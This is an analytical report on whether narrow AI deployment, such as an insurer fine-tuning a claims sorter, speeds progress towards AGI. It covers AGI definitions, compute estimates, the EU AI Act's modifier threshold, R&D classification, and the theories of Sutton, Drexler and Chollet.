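# Does current AI work bring general intelligence closer? Frontier development, narrow applications and the timing of AGI

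## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI is a system built or adapted for one task or a few related ones, such as a chess engine, a spam filter or a program that reads number plates. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to classify. A single model can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a tax form, but it may be far better at one of these tasks than at another.

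A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models currently available. Many other firms adapt an existing model to a specific job. For example, a hospital uses one to summarise X-ray reports, and an insurer uses one to sort claims. Neither is trying to build AGI, but their work might still bring it closer, delay it or make no difference. It is also unclear whether frontier models are generally able systems or large collections of separate skills.

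### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used almost anywhere that an operation needs human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book's definition also required the system to learn, so that it could solve kinds of problem it knew nothing about when it was created.

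OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could do most paid jobs better than people would qualify, even if it could not follow the plot of a film. It probably would not qualify if it needed a person to break each job into steps, because the definition requires autonomy.

The other common approach defines AGI by breadth of mental ability, without reference to paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognition that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Ten domains, including mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage and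 visual processing, each count for 10% of a total score, and AGI means 100%. This equal weighting limits how much narrow work can raise the score. A system that reads and writes better than anyone alive still earns only 10 points for it, and a system that cannot store new memories loses 10 points whatever else it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

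Definitions in this second family also differ in which people they compare a system with. In a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, though a different ten that includes attention, metacognition and social cognition. But they would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished at least upper secondary school, and would report its strengths and weaknesses across the ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that *A Definition of AGI* does not state whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only perform when a person prompts it.

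Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's definition with eight others in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". They liked its focus on what a system does rather than how it works, and they granted that economic value can be measured. But they objected that some tasks that clearly require intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. The definition also seems to require deployment, which would exclude a system that could do the work but was legally barred from use.

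Whether AGI requires deployment matters for the insurer. If AGI arrives only when machines actually do most paid work, somebody has to install models in insurance offices, hospitals and law firms, and adapting models to jobs is then part of reaching AGI by definition, which makes the question too easy. Morris and colleagues hold that demonstrating the ability should be enough, without deployment, and AGI has that meaning from here on unless another is stated. Under this definition, installing a model in an insurance office doesn't in itself bring AGI closer, and can affect AGI only through models that somebody trains later.

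Some people would rather drop AGI as a target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it is a poor test of generality, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. François Chollet similarly defines intelligence by efficiency in learning new skills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has conceded that AGI is not a "super-useful term", according to The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*. OpenAI has moved in the same direction, with a new set of principles that focuses less on AGI than its charter did, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes. The term has survived because people still want to know when systems will be able to do roughly everything that people can do with their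 minds, and no better name for that has caught on.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid. The grid rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many kinds of task it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
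| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | human piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of toxic comments | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none yet |
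| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

The placements in the last column are three years old, so they aren't a reliable guide to today's models, but the logic of the grid is less dated. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a test of written English compares the machine with people who are fluent in English. A general system is rated by the minimum level it reaches across most tasks, not by its best performance. A language model that writes short essays as well as a competent adult but does mathematics like a beginner stays at level 1 until it improves in its weak subjects.

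Morris and colleagues declined to specify which tasks make up the grid's general column, or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%. The grid's split into narrow and general is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out finer levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property, when systems can master a few tasks, many tasks, or many very different tasks.

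Still, the grid shows how two forecasters could agree about every future machine and yet give dates for AGI that lie years apart. Morris and colleagues put most older definitions of AGI at about level 2 of the general column and OpenAI's, which they read as a threshold for replacing labour, nearer level 4. The grid also separates narrow progress from general progress. The insurer's claims sorter may improve from Competent to Expert to Exceptional without ever leaving the narrow column, and the question is whether that improvement also advances any system in the general column.

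### How a frontier model is made and adapted

Suppose an insurer receives a few thousand claims a day and wants software to sort them into three groups: pay at once, send to an adjuster, or check for fraud. It starts with a model that other organisations have already mostly trained.

The first and broadest stage is pre-training. A developer collects an enormous quantity of text and other data and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program then compares this forecast with the token that really came. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about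 4.6. Over a whole text the penalty is

L(θ) = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters and yₜ for the token at position t. The program nudges θ so as to make L smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody tells the model to learn grammar or arithmetic or the rules of motor insurance. It picks up some of each because they help with the forecast.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering questions, and post-training makes it usable. One part of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a reward for results such as code that passes its tests or a correct mathematical answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*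 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts as "post-training" some techniques that involve no training, such as letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. The narrower sense, which covers only later training, is more useful for discussing where abilities come from.

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Each request takes computing power, and more if the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Inference does not ordinarily change the model's weights, so a model that has sorted a million claims is the same as it was before the first, unless somebody collects the results and trains it on them.

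The next stage is adaptation by outsiders. The insurer's options depend on the kind of model. With a closed-weight model, it sends each claim to the developer's servers and pays for the answers. With an open-weight model, it can download the parameters and change them, as *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Our insurer chooses an open-weight model. It gathers several years of old claims, each labelled with the pile an experienced employee put it in, and fine-tunes the model on them. The penalty is the same as in pre-training, but the model is now given the text of a claim and has to predict the employee's decision.

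This can take little computing power. A common method, Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model contains a 4,096 by 4,096 table, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and trains only the roughly 65,000 numbers in those two tables.

In a similar real project, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026, *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*) fine-tuned an open-weight model with LoRA on a company's historical warranty claims. Their model drafts the repair or other corrective action for a claim but does not sort claims. It runs on the company's own premises so that customers' data stays there. As is typical of adapted models, it was trained in stages by different developers. Meta pre-trained the underlying Llama model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek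 trained it further on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, and Mo and colleagues then trained it on the warranty claims.

The insurer's correction stays on the insurer's computers, so it doesn't make the developer's next model better at sorting claims or at anything else. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that the insurer exists. If the insurer had chosen a closed model, the developer would at least have received a fee. The fine-tuned sorter is also an unusual example of narrow AI, because it retains most of what it learned in pre-training. Researchers have more formal schemes for classifying such cases.

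### Four questions in one

"Does current AI work bring AGI closer?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

1. Where does the effort go? The money, computing power and skilled labour in AI divide somehow between training frontier models and putting models to use, and the division limits how large any effect can be.
2. Does training on narrow tasks yield general ability? The technical name for this is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that the training did not include. For the insurer, the question is whether a model that has studied claims gets any better at contracts, or chess.
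3. Do narrow applications speed frontier work indirectly? The insurer might pay a frontier developer, or turn up a failure that researchers then fix, or help persuade investors that there is a market.
4. Do they displace it? The engineer who tunes the claims sorter is not improving a frontier model that week, and a chip that answers customers is not running an experiment.

The question about transfer also applies to frontier developers, because they too train on narrow tasks during post-training. If training on a thousand separate tasks adds up to general ability, it is a route to AGI, but if training on each task improves only that task, developers must add abilities one at a time. A negative answer for the insurer's small model would not settle the matter for a frontier model that trains on far more tasks at once. It would also leave the indirect questions open, because a claims sorter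 that teaches no general skill could still help pay for a model with general skills. Speeding and displacement can both happen at the same company in the same year, so their net effect matters.

### What "contributes" means

In this report, work contributes to AGI if it makes AGI arrive earlier than it would have without that work. If AGI arrives at date T but would have arrived at T₀ without the work, the contribution is T₀ − T. This is negative if the work delayed AGI, and zero if the work, however clever or profitable, did not change the date.

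This is a stricter test than asking whether the work was useful to somebody who later built AGI. A frontier developer might adopt a technique from the insurer's engineers that its own staff would have found a week later, in which case the project brought AGI closer by a week at most. Anyone using the test also has to say what the people and machines would have been doing otherwise. If the insurer's engineers would have written payroll software, cancelling the project would not free them to work on AGI. If a frontier developer would have hired them, the project delayed that developer's work, and the delay has to be subtracted from any time the project saved.

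Nobody can observe the world without the work, so every estimate of T₀ is an inference. The date T is also imprecise. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Altman said that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time", and that people will probably not agree on the month or even the year. The comparison still works as long as both worlds use the same definition. One can be quite unsure when a system will reach level 2 of the general column and still have grounds for thinking that some kind of work will bring that date forward.

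The answer also depends on how much narrow work the comparison removes. The total effect compares the actual world with one that has no narrow applications, such as claims sorters or customer-service bots. The marginal effect compares it with a world that lacks only one project, such as this insurer's. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million narrow projects together bring AGI forward by three years, an average of about a minute and a half per project. That average is a poor guide to the effect of one more project, because the first few hundred might have accounted for nearly all of the three years by convincing investors that AI sells. In that case, one more project would add nothing.

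The total and marginal effects can have opposite signs. Commercial use as a whole might finance frontier training, while one more project, started after that financing is secure, only hires an engineer whom a frontier developer wanted. An engineer deciding whether to take the job at the insurer needs the marginal figure. A government considering subsidies for AI applications across the economy would change many projects at once, so it needs a figure somewhere between the marginal and the total.

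## How narrow deployment is told apart from foundational research

An engineer or a government that wants to know whether narrow work brings AGI closer needs a rule for deciding which work is narrow. The insurer's claims sorter is clearly narrow, and a university group that studies why neural networks learn at all is clearly doing foundational research. Most AI work lies in between. People who have had to classify it for practical reasons have considered a project's purpose, the computing power it uses, its effect on general ability, or its stage between invention and everyday use. These criteria often lead to different classifications of the same project.

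### Purpose

Government statisticians have counted research spending by purpose for more than half a century. Their handbook is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, from an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for economic statistics. It divides research and development (R&D) into three types:

- Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
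- Applied research is original investigation that also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim.
- Experimental development is systematic work that draws on existing knowledge, adds to it, and aims at new or better products or processes.

Before it can get any of these labels, a project must qualify as R&D by being novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Statisticians then choose among the types by looking at the expected use of the results, how soon anyone could apply them, and in how many fields. In its computer science examples, the OECD classifies a study of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data as basic research, and an investigation of how the spam business works, aimed at reducing spam, as applied research.

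The insurer's project probably isn't R&D. The OECD excludes business software that a firm develops with known methods and existing tools, and holds that using software for a new purpose is not by itself an advance. It also excludes customising a product for a particular use, unless the work adds knowledge that "significantly improves the base program". That exception matters for AGI because narrow work is most likely to bring AGI closer when it improves the underlying model. The insurer's correction improves only its own sorter. The project by Mo and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on warranty claims, is harder to classify. They tested their method and published the results, which is some evidence of novelty and transferability, so a statistician might count their project as research and the insurer's very similar one as ordinary software work.

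Large training runs are hard to classify using the OECD manual, which dates from 2015, before large language models, so applying it to them takes some interpretation. The OECD expects research to have a broader range of possible applications the more fundamental it is, and it's natural to expect those applications to be further off too. Pre-training doesn't fit this pattern, because a frontier developer expects people to use the model in nearly every field, as with basic research, but also expects to sell access within months, as with development. The outcome is uncertain, as the OECD requires, since the developer can't say in advance how good the model will be at tax law. Yet the training method may contain little that the developer hasn't used before.

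The manual's closest comparison to a large training run is an expensive prototype, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers. Engineers may build one almost entirely from existing technology, and it may serve customers while they learn from it. The OECD counts only the additional cost of the prototype's experimental features as R&D. Suppose a training run costs $500 million, of which $50 million pays for trying new techniques. Statisticians would count only the $50 million as R&D, although all $500 million went into the model's general ability. If AGI comes mostly from scaling up known methods, R&D statistics would leave out most of the work that produced it.

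A project's purpose is also an unreliable guide to what people learn from it. The OECD points out that experimental development can inform basic research, and it designed its categories to measure R&D, not to predict where discoveries will come from.

### Compute

The European Union needed a dividing line for legal reasons. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting training and having a copyright policy, but doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company as the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions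 or multiplications.

The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative". It thinks a modifier should become a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses the share of compute as a convenient stand-in for that effect. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). They include fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

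For many large language models, a simple formula approximates training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because the program spends about two operations per parameter on predicting each token and about four on working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

Suppose the insurer's open-weight model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The insurer fine-tunes all the parameters once on 200,000 old claims of about 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. This takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1 part in 150,000 of the original compute. LoRA would take even less, because it doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. To reach one third of the original compute, the insurer would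 need 5 trillion tokens, which would take about 9,000 years to collect at 3,000 claims a day.

Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so for full fine-tuning the rule amounts to comparing numbers of tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly for this reason, since an absolute one would have been easier to cross with a large model than with a small one. Modifiers who don't know the original compute and cannot estimate it use a fallback threshold, which for a model like the insurer's is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². This is roughly 80 billion tokens of fine-tuning instead of 5 trillion, so not knowing the original figure lowers the threshold about sixtyfold.

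The rule is poor at identifying foundational research for two reasons. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research into more efficient training techniques. It also treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, so a developer cannot cross the one-third threshold by modifying its own model. Both choices make sense for deciding who has to file documents, but they mean a laboratory could invent the next major training method without using any compute that counts under the rule.

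The European Commission uses training compute as a proxy for generality, but calls it imperfect. It normally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with ten times that much compute to transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose if it could do little else.

Regulators could instead measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In a report for the Commission's research service, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) described two ways to do this. One is to test the original and modified models and compare their abilities or individual answers. The other is to predict the change from proxies such as compute and the amount of data. They concluded that there is no objective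 point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They also knew of no way to establish an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. So the insurer's 1 part in 150,000 does not prove that its model has barely changed. A big change also does not necessarily make a model more general, because fine-tuning can narrow the range of tasks it does well.

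### Effect on general ability

Some AI safety researchers have tried to identify work that raises general ability so that they can avoid doing it by accident. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, contains a checklist for researchers to apply to their own projects. Several questions concern "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI systems more capable in general. These include whether the project advances general goals such as prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning or planning, whether the skill it improves goes together with general aptitude in people, and whether it makes AI safer only by making it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a yes as some evidence, but not decisive evidence, that the project does not improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

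The list of general goals is so long that much ordinary engineering qualifies. LoRA would qualify because it improves efficiency, although many people use it to adapt a model to one narrow job. The claims sorter would not qualify, because it improves the classification of claims rather than classification in general.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, quantifies this kind of judgement. The researchers gave each of several dozen models a general capability score summarising its results on many different tests, then measured how closely these scores correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always do better on the benchmark, while a correlation near 0 means that general capability is little help in predicting the result. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and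 training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals that can be separated from general capability, so they favour low correlations. Someone looking for progress towards AGI would be more interested in high ones, but a high correlation doesn't show that improving a narrow skill improves general capability. Suppose that across 40 models, accuracy at sorting claims rises steadily with general capability. The insurer can infer that a better base model will probably give it a better sorter, but not that training a model on claims will make it better in general.

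Judging a particular project takes a comparison of the same model before and after the work. A researcher picks a broad set of tests that have nothing to do with the training, runs them on the original model and on the modified one, and subtracts:

effect = G(after) − G(before).

If the insurer's model scored 60 on such a set both before and after fine-tuning, the project added no general ability to it, however well it now sorts claims. If the score fell to 57, the model lost some of its other skills in learning to sort claims. The correlation test can help to choose the tests for this comparison, since a benchmark that tracks general capability across many models is more likely to reveal a general gain. The comparison still has to rule out accidental overlap between the training data and the tests. A model trained on thousands of insurance claims will probably get better at reading insurance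 policies too, but that task is fairly close to its training.

### Stage of development

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of methods, such as large language models, from the development of applications, which are products that people and firms can use. The later stages are adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use an application, and diffusion, the wider process by which adoption spreads through society. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these stages move at different speeds, because a firm may have to reorganise its work before it benefits much from a new product. Methods can therefore advance quickly while the economy changes slowly.

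The scheme seems to classify the insurer correctly, as a company that develops and adopts an application but invents no methods. It is harder to apply to a company like OpenAI, which develops methods, sells applications based on them and uses those applications in its own offices. Even a single release can contain both a new training method and a new product, so the scheme works better for individual pieces of work than for whole companies.

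Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues developed a more visual version in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which charts a technology's readiness against its generality. Readiness runs from 1 to 9 on a scale that NASA developed for space technology. At level 1, researchers have only observed the basic principles; at level 4, they have shown that the parts work together in a laboratory; and at level 9, the complete system has worked successfully in actual use. Generality is the range of tasks or conditions that a version of the technology can handle.

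On such a chart, a robot vacuum cleaner has high readiness and low generality. A robot that could clean and tidy any home would be much more general but far less ready. Curves on these charts tend to slope downwards because the more general version of a technology is usually less mature. The claims sorter might climb from level 4 to level 9 as the insurer moves it from a trial on old claims to daily use, without becoming any more general. Progress towards AGI requires raising the readiness of highly general versions. Readiness also differs from performance, which is rated in the grid by Morris and colleagues. AlphaGo played Go better than nearly everyone alive, but a high performance rating does not establish that a system is reliable enough to put into service.

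A chart like this shows where each technology stands, but not whether advancing one helped to advance another. It therefore can't show whether work on the claims sorter contributes to more general technology.

### Four projects under the four tests

The tests are easier to compare on particular projects, so this section adds three examples to the insurer's. In the first, a start-up uses large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the same 70-billion-parameter model bookkeeping, rewarding it whenever it finds the errors in a set of accounts. In the second, a frontier developer post-trains its own model on programming tasks. In the third, a laboratory tests a new architecture (a new arrangement of the calculations inside a model) by training small models from scratch.

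| Project | Purpose | Compute | Effect on general ability | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's claims sorter | probably not R&D | about 1/150,000 of the original, so not a provider | probably little or none | application and adoption |
| Start-up's bookkeeping model | experimental development, or applied research if the training method is new | probably far below one third | unknown until someone runs unrelated tests | application, perhaps also method |
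| Frontier developer's coding post-training | mostly experimental development | one-third rule does not apply to its own model | unknown, but any gain goes into a frontier model | method and application |
| Laboratory's new architecture | basic or applied research | exploratory compute does not count | none at first, possibly large later | method |

Only the insurer's project is narrow on every test. The start-up's project looks narrow by purpose and by compute. Suppose the start-up trains the model on 20 billion tokens of the model's own attempts. By the formula above, that takes 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/750 of the original training. Even if the Commission also counted the compute that generated the attempts, the total would stay far below a third of the original. But bookkeeping involves following long calculations and noticing mistakes, and a model that learned to do these things well might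 improve at other work too, even if the training used only a small share of compute.

Even if the start-up's model becomes more generally capable, AGI may not be closer. If the model's score on a broad test rises from 50 to 55 while the best frontier models already score 70, the start-up has only narrowed the gap with existing systems. The start-up's work would affect the date of AGI if frontier developers copied its training method, or if its model overtook theirs.

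A statistician may give the frontier developer's coding project the same label as the start-up's, because both aim to improve a product. But any general gain from the frontier developer's project goes directly into a model at the frontier, and the same staff can use what they learned to train the next one. The one-third rule does not capture this, because it concerns companies that modify other people's models.

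The criteria conflict most over the new architecture. It is foundational by purpose and by stage, but its compute does not count under the Commission's rule. A before-and-after test would also show no progress, because the laboratory's small models are probably worse than existing ones at nearly everything. The architecture could still improve every later frontier model if it works at a larger scale. Even if it fails, the OECD would regard the project as research, and other laboratories might save time by not trying the same idea.

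The effect test is the relevant one for the timing of AGI, but it needs some adjustment. A before-and-after test measures only the current model, whereas a project's contribution, T₀ − T, depends on later frontier models and on how soon someone else would have made the same discovery.

Suppose the laboratory's architecture has a 5% chance of success, and success would bring AGI forward by 120 days compared with waiting for another group to find it. The expected contribution is 6 days. If the frontier developer's coding project were certain to bring AGI forward by a week, it would contribute slightly more, even though the laboratory's work is more foundational in the ordinary sense. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for real projects. But the comparison shows that foundational research doesn't necessarily bring AGI forward more than product development does.

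Compute still affects timing, because the coding project uses chips that could have run architecture experiments. The insurer's 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP are too few to displace frontier research noticeably.

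## Three theories of how narrow work relates to general ability

We would need a theory of where general ability comes from to replace those invented figures with real estimates. Three well-known theories have different implications for the insurer's claims sorter. If general ability comes from simple methods and growing computation, the sorter will be obsolete in a few years and leave little behind. If it comes from many services working together, the sorter might be a tiny piece of AGI. If it means learning new things quickly, a thousand such sorters might bring AGI no closer.

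### Computation overtakes hand-built knowledge

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases his argument on the falling price of computation. Over the few years of a typical project, a researcher's computing budget looks roughly fixed, so the obvious way to improve results is to build in human knowledge of the problem. Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use more of it outperform the others. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks two kinds of method can keep improving with more computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

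He supports this with the history of four fields. The machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computing. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

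In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge always helps at first but later stops helping and can even hold the work back. Suppose an insurer's general model sorts 70% of claims correctly, and better base models add 4 percentage points a year. Its engineers write several hundred rules that immediately raise accuracy to 80%, but the rules are tied so closely to the old model that each year's upgrade adds only 1 point. The model without rules would catch up after three years and four months. The insurer might still be right to write the rules, because it has to sort claims in the meantime.

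This history is about methods, which limits what it implies about AGI. The machine that beat Kasparov used a general method but could only play chess. Applying Sutton's history to AGI also requires assuming that general methods will produce a broadly able system if they have broad enough data and enough computation. Developers who pre-train models on trillions of tokens are betting that this assumption is true. The insurer's fine-tuned sorter also learns from examples instead of following rules, so it isn't quite the kind of work Sutton warns against. But a LoRA correction fits only the model it was trained on, so when the insurer moves to a better base model, it can keep little besides the labelled claims.

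It's unclear how far the pattern extends. The economist DeLong (2025) reposted Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and agreed that scale keeps winning, but asked for what range of problems this holds. Chess and Go programs can generate as many practice games as computer time allows, whereas an insurer can't generate real claims. Speech and vision suggest that unlimited practice isn't essential, although learning in those fields still took very large datasets.

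Chollet (2019) raises a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He cites a theorem that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner can do well only by making assumptions that suit its world. He thinks people learn quickly because they are born with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, and that developers should build these into general AI. Sutton lists nearly the same things, "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", as examples of what researchers should stop building in. Sutton thinks the world is too complex for such simple accounts, and that systems should discover its structure.

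Sutton does accept some built-in assumptions, however. He approves of vision networks that use convolution, which assumes something about space by applying the same small detector all over an image. The dispute is therefore over how much to build in, and the theorem can't settle it. Examples from Sutton's four fields favour building in little, but he chose the fields himself, and success at known tasks is weak evidence about how efficiently a system will learn new ones.

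### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI should be pictured as a set of services rather than a single artificial mind. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or planning a route. Learning and doing happen in the same brain in people but can be separated in software, so a developer can train a translation system and then deploy a copy that no longer learns.

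Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The crucial service is therefore the one that develops other services. It interprets a client's request, proposes designs, and then builds, tests and upgrades the result. He calls the full set of services comprehensive AI services. On this view, a collection of narrow products such as sorters, translators and route planners isn't enough, because it would still have gaps that only human engineers could fill. A tool that could turn any firm's old files into a working sorter would do more for general ability than the insurer's sorter does.

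His argument that such a collection will emerge starts by assuming that advances in AI let people automate all human tasks, a little at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI will gradually automate them too, which speeds up further advances. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but a sceptic about AGI would reject the assumption. The argument still supports the claim that if machines eventually do everything, they needn't do it as one agent.

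Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop a similar idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A plans the work and has agent B search for company filings and market news. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results.

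They expect the economy to move this way because frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses settle for cheaper models that are good enough. Shared communication standards would let agents find and hire one another. Such a network would count as AGI if it routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive domains. It might reach that point without anyone noticing. The insurer's sorter can't be part of such a network while it runs unconnected on the insurer's own computers. It would join one if the insurer let outside agents send it claims for a fee, but it would bring AGI forward only if the network had no other way to get claims sorted.

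The financial example requires too much of agent A, which has to know which figures matter and notice when agent C has misread a filing. If A can do that for any task, A already has most of the general ability. If it can't, the network can handle only jobs that somebody has planned for it. Tomašev and colleagues say that a smarter coordinator could suddenly turn a network into AGI, which somewhat supports this objection. They also suggest that agents could manage without a coordinator by buying skills from one another. Markets let people make things that nobody could make alone, but those people are already general learners.

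In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives reasons to expect more unified systems. Gwern argues against a proposal that advanced AI should only offer advice, as Google Maps does, and leave the decisions to people. The economic argument is that people slow such systems down. If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double its speed. Gwern also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, experiments and tools. Because an agent can always decline to act, Gwern adds, with enough training it should do at least as well as a system that only gives advice.

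This counts against splitting a job among services with fixed hand-offs, since no single learner then controls the whole job. It doesn't refute Drexler, whose services include self-driving cars and other agents that act on their own. Both views are compatible with an agent that calls on specialised services when they help. Most of the system's generality would then come from that agent.

Drexler's report also came out in early 2019, before it was standard to pre-train one large model and adapt it to many jobs. By the earlier figures, some 150,000 firms could each fine-tune a sorter like the insurer's before their combined compute matched that of the original training run. Here general ability came first, and each service was derived from it with little extra compute. Robin Hanson titled a 2019 response to Drexler *How lumpy AI services?*, according to the reading list in *Comprehensive AI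 services*. "Lumpy" is a good word for a technology in which one large investment provides most of what thousands of services can do.

A defender can answer that Drexler was describing what AI systems do, however they are built. He even expected a good translation service to need broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. Specialists may also remain cheaper to run, as Tomašev and colleagues argue. We can infer from low running costs what insurers will buy, but not whether a network of cheap models will reach AGI before one expensive model does. Tomašev and colleagues also based their case for networks partly on the weakness of single models, most of which then struggled with software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026 the research group METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the equivalent figure for an early version of Claude Mythos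 Preview at 16 hours or more.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet thinks AI researchers have been wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. We take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine can play well without that ability. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good action for each, and responds to any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the program could master the game and still be useless for anything else.

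His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Weaker players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. He writes of chess that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

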